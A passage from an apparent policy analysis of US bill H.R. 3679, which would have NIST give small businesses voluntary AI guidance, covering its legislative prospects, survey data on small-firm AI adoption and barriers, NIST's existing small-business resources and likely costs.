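The House bill has also become part of a larger proposal, the American Leadership in AI Act (H.R. 8516), which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced on 27 April 2026. The larger bill combines more than 20 bipartisan proposals, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Advance American Leadership* (2026). The contents list in the U.S. House of Representatives' *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026) includes a part called "Small Business Artificial Intelligence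 Advancement", whose only section has the same heading as the operative section of H.R. 3679.

The package is harder to pass than the small bill it contains. It also covers lawsuits over sexual deepfakes, penalties for AI-enabled fraud and protection for whistleblowers, so the House referred it to seven committees. LegiScan showed no progress on it after the day it was introduced. Of the nine related bills listed there, only H.R. 3679 had passed either chamber. The package might give the proposal a second chance if H.R. 3679 stalls, but it doesn't speed up action in the Senate.

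A more ambitious draft from June 2026 appears to leave the proposal out. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Trahan's office describes rules for the most advanced AI models, outside audits of their developers and a temporary override of some state AI laws. It also lists several education and research provisions found in the Lieu–Obernolte package, but nothing resembling H.R. 3679.

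### The routes left before January

This Congress ends at noon on 3 January 2027, which leaves about four weeks, including the holidays.

The quickest route is unanimous consent. Party leaders first ask all senators' offices whether anyone objects. If nobody does, a senator can ask the full Senate to take the bill from the committee and pass it, often in less than a minute and without a hearing or a recorded vote. If the Senate passes the House text unchanged, the bill goes to the President.

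Unanimous consent suits a short bill with no declared opponents, but a single senator can block it by objecting. That senator might object for reasons unrelated to the bill, such as to gain leverage on another issue. The Senate could still pass the bill through ordinary procedure, but that could take days of floor time, and ending debate would require 60 votes if anyone resisted. Leaders are very unlikely to devote that much of December to voluntary guides for small firms.

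Congress could instead add the text to a bill it has to pass, such as an end-of-year spending bill or the annual defence authorisation, which often carries provisions that have little to do with defence. Section 22A, the part of the NIST Act that H.R. 3679 would amend, became law this way in the defence authorisation for fiscal year 2021. If negotiators did the same with H.R. 3679, the bill's own list of actions might not show it, so an unchanged list does not rule this out.

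The President normally has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a bill. If the President does neither, the bill becomes law, unless Congress has adjourned for good before the ten days are up. In that case the bill dies, which is known as a pocket veto. A bill passed in the last days of December would therefore need the President's signature.

The bill will probably lapse. By September it had spent more than six months in committee without any recorded action, and it has no obvious champion in the Senate. Its chances are still better than those of most stalled bills, because it is short, the House has already passed it, and a senator who wanted to add it to a larger bill would have little to negotiate.

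### If the bill lapses

If the bill expired, the House's approval would expire with it, and supporters would need to get a new bill through the House before the Senate could consider it. They could reuse the text, as Collins and Stevens largely did in 2025, and the committee would probably need little time to study it. The Lieu–Obernolte package would expire on the same day.

Both lead sponsors chose to run for the Senate in 2026, Collins in Georgia and Stevens in Michigan, instead of seeking re-election to the House. A new House version would therefore need a different lead sponsor. Gottheimer, who sponsored both H.R. 3679 and the Lieu–Obernolte package, would be a natural candidate if he is in the next House.

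Starting again would also push back NIST's deadlines, which run from the day the bill becomes law. H.R. 3679 took almost nine months to pass the House after it was introduced. At the same pace, a version introduced in January 2027 would pass the House around late September. Even if the Senate and the President approved it at once, NIST would not have to review the resources for the first time until autumn 2029, more than five years after Collins and Stevens first proposed the idea.

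## Do small firms lag in using AI, and what holds them back?

Small US firms use AI less than large ones, although nobody gave figures in the House debate. In Census Bureau surveys covering roughly the three months to early October 2026, about 23% of firms with one to four employees said they had recently used AI, compared with 41% of firms with 250 or more. The evidence is weaker for the sponsors' explanation that small firms lack money and know-how. Most firms with no plans to use AI say it doesn't apply to their business, and very few mention cost.

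### Whom the Census Bureau asks, and what

These rates come from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), the bureau splits a sample of about 1.2 million businesses into six panels and sends each panel the questions once every 12 weeks for a year, so about 200,000 firms receive them every two weeks. Only about 10% responded last winter. If the firms that don't respond use AI more or less than those that do, the rates will be too low or too high, and it isn't obvious which.

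The survey covers only nonfarm businesses that have employees, so it leaves out about four-fifths of the small businesses the bill is meant to help. The National Federation of Independent Business, a lobby group for small firms, also surveys owners without employees. NFIB (2025) found that 35% of them had introduced new or significantly improved technology of any kind in the previous two years, compared with 51% of businesses with one to nine employees and 75% of those with 50 or more. If AI follows the same pattern, the Census rates overstate its use among all the small businesses the bill is meant to help. But AI may not follow it, since a freelance copywriter with no employees may well use AI every day.

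The Bureau asks whether the business used AI in the last two weeks, but it has changed the wording twice:

- From September 2023, it asked about using AI "in producing goods or services".
- From 17 November 2025, it asked about using AI "in any of its business functions".
- From 19 October 2026, it asked about "Super Intelligence or SI", and explained that this was formerly called AI. An executive order had required the new name.

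*AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) puts the national rate at about 10% just before the first change and about 18% after it. EIG, an economic policy think tank, points out that the old question missed uses such as making marketing material or organising tax information. The jump came mostly from the new question, not from a sudden rise in AI use over a few weeks, so rates from before and after November 2025 are not comparable.

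The switch to "Super Intelligence" seems to have mattered much less. The national rate was 24.6% in the last survey with the old name and 24.2% and 25.0% in the next two, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied. The new name may have confused some respondents. At the end of 2025, 10–11% of businesses were unsure whether they used AI, according to Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve research note. After the change the figure was 13.9%, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026), which adds that no one has established a link.

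### AI use by size of firm

Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged the last six surveys before the name change, which smooths out some of the noise in any single one:

| Employees | Share of firms that used AI in the last two weeks |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | 23.3% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

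Among US employers with fewer than 50 employees, about 95% of the total, the rate of AI use barely varies with size. It rises clearly only above 50 employees, so almost all small employers are behind the largest companies by a similar amount.

These size classes don't match the bill's definition of a small business, but the mismatch affects too few firms to change the picture.

Comparing firms also exaggerates the difference between their workers. A firm can count as a user if one employee uses AI for its business, and a large firm has more employees who might. Suppose every worker in the country had a 1% chance of using AI in a given two-week period, independently of everyone else. About 3% of three-person firms would count as users, compared with 95% of 300-person firms. Real workers share tools and policies with their colleagues, so the actual effect is weaker. But Allen likewise notes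 that larger firms are more likely to meet the threshold for answering yes, even though AI may matter less to their business.

A firm's industry matters about as much as its size. In the survey period ending 3 May 2026, AI use was 39.7% in the information sector, which includes software and publishing, and around 14% in retail, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Allen puts the rate at 8% in hotels and restaurants at the end of 2025. A small software company is therefore probably more likely to use AI than a much larger restaurant chain.

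### Has the gap widened since 2023?

In late 2023, between 3% and 5% of firms in every size class used AI to produce goods or services. By September 2025 the range had widened to between 7% and 13%, with the largest firms at the top, though the smallest weren't at the bottom. Allen reports that under the old question, firms with 250 or more employees and those with one to four consistently had the highest rates.

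Under the broader question, the rate for the largest firms rose from around 30% at the start of 2026 to 40.7% in October. The national rate, averaged from Kent Applied's figures over the same six-survey periods, rose from 17.9% to 23.3%. The national rate is a fair proxy for small firms because they make up nearly all employers, so the gap between the largest firms and small ones grew from about 12 percentage points to about 17.

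However, large firms were roughly 1.7 times as likely as the average firm to use AI in both periods. Small firms are therefore behind, but their use is growing at nearly the same percentage rate. In October, they still used AI less than the largest companies had in January.

Most of the recent growth among small firms seems to have come after the spring. The U.S. Census Bureau found that between December 2025 and May 2026, AI use rose among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones. The national rate then rose from 19.5% in early May to 24.6% in early October. Large firms can't explain that rise, because firms with 50 or more employees are only 5% of employers. A ten-point jump among them would add only half a point to the national rate.

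### Why other surveys report much higher rates

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Empowering Small Business* (2026) reports that 66% of small businesses use AI, up from 23% in 2023. The 66% figure is nearly three times the Census rate. Estimates from other sources range from about 40% to nearly 80%, mostly because they count different things.

Estimates of AI adoption differ partly because surveys weight firms differently. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's Survey of Business Uncertainty puts adoption at 78%, but it weights firms by employment, so a company with 500 workers counts 100 times as much as one with five. The figure is roughly the share of the workforce employed at firms that use AI. Weighting by employment also raises the Census rate for last winter from 18% to 32%, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*.

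Weighting explains only part of the difference, because the Atlanta Fed's unweighted rate is still 69%. Its sample also contains far more large companies, with only 38% of the answers coming from firms with fewer than 50 employees. The Atlanta Fed surveys executives and gives them a list of seven technologies, including robotics and image processing. An owner who wouldn't think of a camera that spots faulty parts as "AI" might still tick "image processing" on a list.

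European data suggest that the wording of a survey question has a large effect on the measured rate of AI use. The European Union's survey names eight AI technologies and asks whether firms use any of them for any purpose. On average, the share of firms that use at least one is five times the share using AI for production, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). Applying the European pattern to US data from early 2025 would give a US rate of about 34%, twice what the Census Bureau found after it broadened its question. The European survey excludes firms with fewer than ten employees, but excluding them from the US survey makes little difference. The 34% is an extrapolation, but it suggests that the Census rates may be well below the true level.

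Some sources measure AI use by payments instead of survey questions. Ramp, which provides company cards and expense software, counts a business as an adopter if it paid for an AI product during the month. By that measure, 55.9% of the businesses in its data used AI in September 2026, according to *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026). The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes this as more than half of "all businesses", which is too broad because Ramp's customers have chosen to manage their spending with modern software and are presumably keener on technology than the average firm. Payment data can also understate use. JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI use by small businesses*, which also relies on payments, notes that its method misses free tools and AI features inside other software.

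A survey can also draw on unusually ambitious owners. *How small businesses are really using AI around the country* (Scribner, 2026) reports a survey of 2,474 graduates of a Goldman Sachs training programme for small firms. Of these, 66% used AI for productivity, 64% for written marketing and only 15% for writing or fixing software. The figures show what keen owners do with AI, but an owner who has never taken a business course may use it for none of these tasks.

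The Chamber's 66% is harder to reconcile with the Census rate. Nearly all the businesses it surveyed use at least one technology platform, and 41% use six or more, so they may use more technology than most. The survey may also have counted lighter or less recent AI use. The Chamber is a lobby group that favours wider use of technology, which is another reason not to rely on its figure alone.

#### One firm, five answers

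The twelve-person accounting firm illustrates how much the definitions matter. Suppose a bookkeeper there used a free chatbot last week to draft the firm's newsletter, and the owner knows about it. Nobody at the firm uses AI on clients' accounts.

| Measure | Rate | Does the firm count as a user? |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, old question | About 10% of employers, autumn 2025 | No. The newsletter is marketing, and the firm sells accounting |
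| Census Bureau, broader question | 24.6% of employers, early October 2026 | Yes. Marketing is a business function |
| Atlanta Fed survey of executives | 78%, weighted by employment, November 2025 | Yes. Text generation is on the list |
| Real-Time Population Survey, which asks individuals | 41% of workers, November 2025 | The bookkeeper counts, but the other eleven don't |
| Ramp's payment data | 55.9% of businesses in the data, September 2026 | No. The chatbot was free |

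If the bookkeeper had written the newsletter a month earlier, the firm would not count under either Census question. The Census Bureau would not have asked a self-employed bookkeeper either question.

The Census survey is still the best source for testing the sponsors' premise, because employers of every size answer the same question. It is weaker at measuring the overall level of AI use, but that probably matters less for comparing firms by size. The largest firms also lead in the Atlanta Fed's results, although Allen notes that use of language models, the technology behind chatbots, was similar in every size class except the largest.

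### Why some firms don't use AI

Between November 2025 and February 2026, the Census Bureau also asked firms with no plans to use AI in the next six months why not, and let them choose more than one reason. Smith gives North Carolina's results in *Data Show Limited AI Adoption Among North Carolina Businesses* and says the state closely tracks the country as a whole.

| Reason | Share of firms with no plans to use AI | Could guidance help? |
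|---|---|---|
| AI is not applicable to the business | 63% | Not if the owner is right |
| Lack of knowledge about AI | 22% | Yes |
| Privacy or security concerns | 22% | Often. A guide can show how to reduce the risks |
| Cost | 7% | Hardly. It can point to cheaper tools but can't pay for them |
| Lack of skilled workers | 6% | A little. It can't supply staff |

The national figure for "not applicable" is 61.6%, according to Poets & Quants (2026). The results cover employers of all sizes, but they mostly reflect small firms because nearly all employers are small.

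The sponsors' premise looks about half right. Lack of know-how is a real obstacle, but lack of money is a minor one, at least among firms with no plans to use AI. The bill suits that situation because it offers only information.

Guidance could most easily help employers that have no plans to use AI and lack knowledge about it, by a rough estimate some 800,000 firms. Somewhat over a fifth of employers expected to use AI within six months and perhaps another tenth or more were unsure, so around 60% or slightly more had no plans. If 22% of those lack knowledge, they make up about 13% of all employers. Guidance could help more firms if it also persuaded those worried about privacy, but some firms are in both groups.

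Firms that want to use AI but haven't managed to may face different obstacles. *AI Adoption Among Small Businesses*, a paper on the San Francisco Fed's website, draws on a 2024 survey of small firms. Many of those interested in AI reported problems with the cost of suitable tools, the time needed to train staff and upgrade systems, regulation, and knowing how to put AI into practice. The Census question about barriers leaves out firms that plan to start soon, so it probably understates how much money and time matter. A guide can't give owners more time, though a short one would take less time to read.

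The same paper found that other firms had chosen not to use AI. Some worried about accuracy or intellectual property, while others valued human contact with customers or saw no use for AI in their work. Guidance could address the first two concerns, for example by explaining which outputs a person must check. It is unlikely to change the mind of an owner whose customers value talking to a person.

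A survey by ICIC, a nonprofit that works with businesses in poorer urban areas, found that almost three-quarters of small-business owners who didn't use AI blamed a lack of knowledge of new digital tools. This is much higher than the Census figure, probably in part because ICIC asked non-users in general, including some who may want to start, while the Census Bureau asked only firms with no plans to use AI. "New digital tools" is also broader than AI. The true share for small firms as a whole could be well above 22%, but three-quarters seems too high given how many say they have no use for AI.

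#### Does "not applicable" mean what it says?

How much guidance could achieve depends heavily on whether the 63% are right that AI doesn't apply to their business. Someone who repairs bicycles may think of AI as a robot mechanic and answer "not applicable" without knowing that a chatbot could draft replies to customers or translate a supplier's manual. If a third of the 63% were wrong because they knew too little about AI, they would be 21% of the firms with no plans, about as many as those that cite a lack of knowledge.

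Many owners who see little use for AI are probably right, however. A café with four staff and no website has few documents to write, and saving 20 minutes a week may not justify learning a new tool. The large differences in AI use between industries also suggest that its usefulness varies, though they may partly reflect that people in software companies hear more about AI than people in restaurants do.

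The case studies that the bill requires could help owners check whether AI really is irrelevant to their business. But owners who are already sure that it is have little reason to read them, so it may be hardest to reach those who are most likely to be wrong.

### Are cheap chatbots closing the gap anyway?

Small firms may not need the government's help to use AI. General-purpose chatbots cost little or nothing, work in plain English and require no technical staff. The owner of a bicycle shop can ask one how it could help the shop and get advice specific to it, which a general guide can't offer.

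Several findings support this view:

- The national rate of AI use rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, without the bill.
- Use grew faster than firms themselves expected. Bonney and colleagues reported that firms' plans pointed to a rate of about 22% by autumn 2026.
- New businesses start early. JPMorganChase found that 10% of the small firms in its 2025 cohort had paid for an AI service within six months. An earlier cohort took more than six years to reach that level.

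However, the small firms that have started using AI are not closing the gap with large companies. The gap grew by about five percentage points during 2026, when good chatbots were already cheap and widely available. In October, about three-quarters of small employers still didn't report using AI. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Is AI Use Increasing Among Small Businesses?* (2024) suggested only that generative AI might give some small firms an advantage, without necessarily putting small and large firms on an equal footing.

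Cheap tools also don't remove every obstacle that firms report. An accountant can't tell from a low price whether a service keeps clients' tax records, and the company selling it has an interest in making it sound safe. Independent advice seems more useful on questions like this than on how to write a newsletter.

The market is probably solving much of the problem of getting started with AI, though more slowly for small firms than for large ones. Public guidance may still speed up adoption, especially among owners who are interested but worried about privacy. The claim that most small firms will go without AI unless NIST steps in is much harder to defend.

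It is also unclear how much a firm loses by starting late. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, including the United States. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years. A firm that waited until 2026 has therefore probably not lost much yet, though newer models may make waiting more harmful.

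The Chamber found that small businesses that use AI were at least seven percentage points more likely than others to report growth in sales, profits and staff. But growing firms also have more money and more reason to try new tools, so this doesn't show that AI caused the growth. In the Census data, 57% of firms that use AI still do so in only three or fewer business functions. Helping these firms use AI better may be worth more than persuading others to start.

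## What does NIST already offer small firms, and what would the new work cost?

NIST has advised small firms on information security since 2009, but it doesn't seem to have issued a guide to AI for them. An official estimate for a similar bill suggests that writing one would take one employee and about $1 million over five years, or roughly 3 cents per small business. It is harder to say whether the guide would help, because nobody appears to have measured what NIST's cybersecurity advice has achieved.

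### The 2018 law that the bill resembles

Much of H.R. 3679 follows the U.S. Congress' *NIST Small Business Cybersecurity Act* (2018), which required NIST to give small firms "clear and concise" resources on reducing their cybersecurity risks. Some of the wording is identical. Both texts ask for case studies and technology-neutral advice that a wide range of firms can use, and both make that advice voluntary. They differ mainly on timing, distribution and money:

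| | 2018 cybersecurity law | H.R. 3679 |
|---|---|---|
| First resources | Within one year | No deadline |
| Reviews | Required, but on no schedule | At least every two years |
| Fit to the firm | Advice must vary with the firm's size and type and the sensitivity of its data | Case studies must cover a range of sizes and types |
| Distribution | NIST's website, and those of other agencies that choose to take part | The SBA's resource partners |
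| Report to Congress | None | One, within four years |
| Money | NIST's existing funds | Subject to appropriations |

The 2018 law does more than H.R. 3679 to get the work started. The President signed it on 14 August 2018, giving NIST a deadline of August 2019, and NIST set up its website for small firms that year. H.R. 3679 has stronger follow-up requirements, since NIST would have to keep revisiting the material and eventually tell Congress how people had used it.

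The 2018 law also accounts for differences among small firms better than H.R. 3679 does. A clinic that stores patients' records needs more protection than a bicycle repairer with a list of phone numbers, and the law requires NIST's advice to reflect this. The same distinction would be useful for AI, because the main danger for many small firms comes from the data they give the tool. H.R. 3679 calls for varied case studies, but the accompanying advice could be the same for every firm.

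Neither the 2018 law nor H.R. 3679 provides new money for the work. The 2018 law required NIST to find the money in its own budget, but under H.R. 3679, NIST could argue that it had no duty to do the work because Congress had not funded it. NIST probably wouldn't make that argument over such a small sum, especially with both parties in favour. Still, if Congress wants the guides by a particular date, the 2018 wording is safer.

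The 2018 cybersecurity law also took a long time to pass its second chamber. The Senate passed it in September 2017, and the House passed an amended version almost ten months later, in July 2018. The Senate accepted the changes within a week. H.R. 3679 has now waited a little over nine months, which is not unusual for a bill of this kind, but it has far less time left than the cybersecurity bill had at the same stage.

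### What NIST built under it

NIST already runs a website called the Small Business Cybersecurity Corner. Subramanyam told the House that the AI bill would build on this programme. NIST's *Small Business is a Big Priority* (2023) describes the site's collection of videos, planning guides, case studies and advice on threats such as phishing, in which criminals send fake messages to obtain passwords or money, and ransomware, which locks a firm's files until it pays.

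In March 2023 NIST added a "community of interest", through which small firms and trade associations can learn about new material and tell NIST what they need. NIST (2024) planned to work more closely with organisations that advise small firms and to hold more events of its own. H.R. 3679 would therefore write into law an approach NIST had already chosen.

NIST still updates the Corner. In 2026 it added a page on how a small firm can build a cybersecurity team from its own staff and outside suppliers, and in May it held a webinar on the subject.

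NIST also condenses its long technical publications into short introductions. NIST (2024) had four of these "quick-start guides" for small firms in a list it last updated in November 2025:

- One introduces the Cybersecurity Framework, for firms with a modest security plan or none.
- Another introduces the Privacy Framework, with steps under the headings "Ready, Set, Go".
- A guide to the Risk Management Framework helps small organisations start a security and privacy programme. This is an older framework for information systems in general, and not the AI Risk Management Framework, despite the name.
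- The last is a primer on protecting sensitive government information, mostly of use to federal contractors and their suppliers.

None of them is about AI.

NIST can be slow to finish such guides. It first published a guide to information security for small firms in October 2009, nine years before Congress required such guidance, and revised it in 2016. In March 2024 it asked for comments on a second revision, and NIST (2025) followed with a draft for businesses with no employees. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Publishes Draft Cybersecurity Guidance for Small Businesses With No Employees* (2026), it then issued another draft, with comments due by 14 May 2026, more than two years after the March 2024 request.

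The choice of audience was sensible because about four-fifths of small businesses have no employees, and most security advice assumes there is someone to delegate to. Public comments probably also improved the text. But H.R. 3679 doesn't require NIST to consult the public on its drafts, so NIST could publish a short first edition and correct it as readers respond.

### Does anyone use it?

NIST gives only one figure for the reach of its small-business work. In April 2023, it reported that over 1,000 small businesses, about one in every 35,000 in the country, had joined the community of interest in roughly its first month. Membership has presumably grown since, and anyone can read the Corner without joining, so the real audience must be larger, perhaps much larger.

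Some of the outreach suits people who already follow NIST. To join the small-business community of interest, an owner has to expand a series of nested menus and tick "NCCoE Small/Medium Businesses (SMB) COI", according to NIST's *Get Engaged* (2023). The community meets four times a year, from 2 to 3 p.m. Eastern time. NIST doesn't record the meetings, though it sends the slides to those who registered. This is easy for a security consultant or the staff of a trade association, but a café owner in Ohio might be serving lunch during the meetings.

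That may not matter if the consultants and associations pass the advice on, as NIST relies on its resource partners to do. But neither NIST nor anyone else seems to have published a study of how many small firms changed their security because of the Corner, or whether those that did suffered fewer attacks. Subramanyam's comparison shows that NIST can produce this sort of material on its existing budget, but it provides very little evidence of how the material affects firms.

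### The AI Risk Management Framework in a twelve-person firm

NIST's main AI document, the AI Risk Management Framework, can be useful to a small firm if someone explains it in plain language. It divides the work of handling AI risks into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

Take the accounting firm with twelve staff, which wants a tool that reads figures off clients' receipts. It could apply the four functions like this:

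- *Govern* means deciding who is responsible and what the rules are. The owner puts one accountant in charge of the tool and writes half a page of rules. Staff may use only approved tools, and nobody may paste a client's tax records into a free chatbot.
- *Map* means working out what the tool does and whom it could harm. The accountant notes that the tool sends pictures of receipts to the vendor's servers, and that a misread figure could end up in a client's tax return.
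- *Measure* means testing. The accountant runs 200 old receipts through the tool, all of which staff have already entered correctly by hand. It misreads one of the 180 printed receipts but five of the 20 handwritten ones.
- *Manage* means acting on the results. Staff go on entering handwritten receipts themselves, and they check every printed receipt above $500. The owner gets the vendor to agree in writing not to keep the pictures.

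The accountant should repeat the test every few months, because a vendor can change the model behind its product without telling customers. If the owner had seen only the overall error rate of 3%, they might have trusted the tool too much or given up on it. Separating the two kinds of receipt lets the firm use the tool for nine-tenths of the work and avoid most of the mistakes.

All this might take the firm a day or two. The framework itself is much more demanding. It divides the four functions into 72 more specific outcomes, many of which are written for organisations with separate people to build, test, approve and oversee their AI systems. In the accounting firm, one person may do all four jobs.

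*What Do AI Standards Mean for Small and Medium Enterprises*, from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, finds this fault in AI guidance generally. It says most published frameworks claim to apply broadly but in effect assume an organisation with abundant resources. CSET's researchers had already combined the recommendations of many such documents and added detail on how to carry them out, but CSET concedes that even this version is probably too burdensome for smaller firms. A useful guide for them therefore has to leave out most of the framework, and the hard part of writing it is choosing what to keep.

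### What NIST is doing to the framework now

NIST is revising the framework, which is still in its first edition from 2023. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023).

Most of this would make no difference to a firm that reads receipts with AI. It could matter to one that ranks job applicants, if NIST cut practical advice on testing for bias along with the references. Discrimination law would still apply to that firm, whatever the framework contained. The revision also creates a small timing problem, because a guide that NIST wrote today might need changes once the new edition comes out. But waiting would be a mistake, because the four functions are general enough that they will probably remain,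 and the accountant's test with old receipts would be good advice under any edition.

NIST also writes "profiles", which adapt the framework to a particular technology or sector. One is the 2024 Generative AI Profile, which the Texas law mentions. According to I.S. Partners, a compliance firm, NIST has also issued a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. Small firms would be a natural subject for another profile, because those in unrelated trades still share conditions such as having little staff time and buying AI instead of building it.

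NIST is writing a separate profile on AI and cybersecurity. Farmer and Abutouq report in *Cybersecurity Insight* that it released a preliminary draft on 16 December 2025 and took comments until the end of January. The profile covers protecting AI systems, using AI to defend a network and resisting attackers who use AI. It belongs to the Cybersecurity Framework rather than the AI Risk Management Framework, so a firm seeking AI security advice now has two NIST frameworks to choose between.

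The official change from "AI" to "Super Intelligence" adds to the confusion. NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, held working sessions on the draft in spring 2026, and its *Cyber SI Profile* now uses the new term. H.R. 3679 uses the old one throughout. A beginner's guide would need to use it too, or at least explain the new term at the start, because an owner who wants help with a chatbot is unlikely to search for "SI".

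### What could NIST reuse, and what would it have to write?

NIST already has much of the risk material that a small-business collection would need. The bill would require the collection to refer to NIST's AI, privacy and cybersecurity frameworks. Small firms can already read short introductions to the privacy and cybersecurity frameworks, but not to the AI framework. A fifth quick-start guide, built around an example like the accounting firm's, would fill that gap at very little cost.

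NIST could also point to other governments' work, since the bill allows it to "identify" resources as well as develop them. NCSC's *Artificial intelligence guide for small businesses* (2026), joint guidance that New Zealand's cybersecurity agency published in January, explains the security risks of tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, including data leaks, unreliable or manipulated answers, and weaknesses in suppliers' products. Naming familiar tools makes the advice easier to follow, and it shouldn't conflict with the bill's rule on technology neutrality, because a guide can use them as examples without recommending one over another.

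NIST has much less material to reuse for the other half of the job, helping a firm find a good use for AI. Its expertise is in measurement and risk, and its documents are mostly written for organisations that have already decided to use the technology. A restaurant owner who wants to know whether AI could help with staff rotas would find very little in them.

One recent exception shows that NIST can give practical advice about using AI, and not only about its dangers. In August 2026 it issued a draft of its *Quick-Start Guide for Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) for CSF Analysis and Reporting* (2026), which explains how to use AI to analyse an organisation's security against the Cybersecurity Framework and report the results. The comment period ran until 15 October, according to NIST's *Using AI for CSF 2.0 Analysis and Reporting* (2026). But the guide covers a task that NIST knows better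 than anybody and that few small firms perform.

NIST would need to learn about invoices, rotas and customer emails from people who handle them, so the case studies are likely to take most of the effort. Someone would have to find a restaurant, a machine shop and a self-employed bookkeeper who have used AI for long enough to know whether it helped, and get them to talk about what went wrong. Vendors publish plenty of success stories but have little reason to include customers who cancelled, so NIST's case studies would be most valuable if they included those customers.

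### A channel the bill leaves out

NIST's Hollings Manufacturing Extension Partnership, which the 2024 version of the bill included, has centres in every state and Puerto Rico. Their staff visit manufacturers and help them solve production problems.

This is a good way to spread advice about AI, because an adviser can look at the actual work. Suppose a machine shop with 80 workers throws away 4% of its parts. The owner can read on a web page that cameras with image-recognition software sometimes catch faults early, but an adviser on the shop floor can see whether the faults are visible and whether the shop makes enough of any one part to train the software to recognize a good one. Advisers could also collect the case studies and tell NIST which parts of a draft their clients didn't understand.

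The partnership is far larger than anything H.R. 3679 would create. Congress gave it $175 million in each of fiscal years 2023 and 2024, and its centres must raise at least as much from other sources, such as state governments and clients' fees. The Trump administration's budget request for fiscal year 2026 proposed ending the federal funding. Its requests in the President's first term did the same, but Congress kept the programme going.

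The partnership also serves only manufacturers, so it can't replace the SBA's partners. But if H.R. 3679 became law, the centres would probably be the quickest place to test a first draft.

### What would the work cost?

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the nonpartisan agency that tells Congress what bills would cost, reviewed H.R. 3679 shortly before the House vote. CBO's *Legislation Considered Under Suspension of the Rules* (2026) finds no effect on revenues or on direct spending, which is money that a law provides without an annual spending bill, as with Social Security. The finding was hardly in doubt because the bill provides no such money, but the work would still take up NIST's staff time.

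The CBO has also prepared full estimates for both versions of the bill. LegiStorm's *Congressional Budget Office Report Search* dates the one for H.R. 9197 to 1 November 2024. The figures below are for other bills, so they show only the likely scale of the cost.

The nearest comparison is the AI Development Practices Act, which the House Science Committee approved on the same day as H.R. 9197. It would have had NIST write voluntary guidelines for developing and assessing AI systems, update them and report to Congress. In *H.R. 9466, AI Development Practices Act of 2024* (2024), the Congressional Budget Office estimates that this would take one person and cost $270,000 in 2025 and $1 million in total over five years.

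Other estimates show what makes a bill more expensive:

| Bill | The work | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| AI Development Practices Act (2024) | Voluntary guidelines for AI systems | $1 million over 2025–2029, for one employee |
| Small Business Artificial Intelligence Training Act (2024) | AI training material for small firms | $2 million over 2024–2029 |
| AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act (2024) | Standards for AI security flaws, changes to a national database and a process for reporting incidents | $3 million over 2025–2029, for three employees |
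| AI Advancement and Reliability Act (2024) | A new AI centre at NIST and a consortium to support it | $10 million authorised |
| Post Quantum Cybersecurity Standards Act (2025) | Standards for a new form of encryption, and grants to help organisations adopt it | $104 million over 2026–2031 |

The second row comes from the Congressional Budget Office's *S. 4487, Small Business Artificial Intelligence Training Act of 2024* (2024), which covers an earlier version of the Cantwell–Moran bill. That version has the same audience as H.R. 3679. The third and fourth rows come from the same office's *H.R. 9720, AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2024) and *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024).

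H.R. 3679 would probably cost between $1 million and $2 million over five years, near the top of the table. It would require more than the AI Development Practices Act did in some respects, because NIST would have to gather case studies and work with the SBA on distribution. But NIST could save time by choosing existing guides instead of writing its own.

The last row shows that advice costs much less than financial help. In the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3259, Post Quantum Cybersecurity Standards Act* (2026), nearly all of the $104 million is for grants, at about $30 million a year once the programme is running. NIST is already developing the standards and would need no extra money for them. Administration and reports would cost less than $500,000 over the whole period. The House Science Committee approved H.R. 3259 and H.R. 3679 at the same meeting in June 2025, so its members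 were willing to vote for grants.

Grants for AI would cost far more than guides. If Congress gave $1,000 to each of the roughly 800,000 employers that have no plans to use AI and say they lack knowledge of it, the grants would cost about $800 million, several hundred times the likely cost of H.R. 3679. Most of the money would go to firms that hadn't named cost as their problem.

#### Three cents a firm

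Spread over five years, $1 million comes to 2.9 cents for each of the 34,752,434 small businesses counted by the House Science Committee. Divided only among small businesses with employees, it is about 16 cents each, and among the narrower group of 800,000 employers, it is $1.25 each.

These sums limit what the programme could do. Sending every small business one letter, at 75 cents for printing and postage, would cost about $26 million. A budget of $1 million pays for writing good material, putting it online and talking to the organisations that might pass it on, but not for advertising or for counsellors to meet owners.

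The average matters less than the cost per firm that reads the guide. The government would spend $100 per reader if 10,000 owners read it, but $1 if a million did. Writing the guide costs the same either way, so money spent on finding readers could be worth more than money spent on making the guide longer.

Cost is not a strong argument against the bill. If a thousand firms, a tiny fraction of the audience, each gained $1,000 from better use of AI, their gains would cover the whole amount. The stronger objection is that fewer than a thousand firms might change what they do, or that those firms might have made the same changes without the bill.

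### Does NIST have the people?

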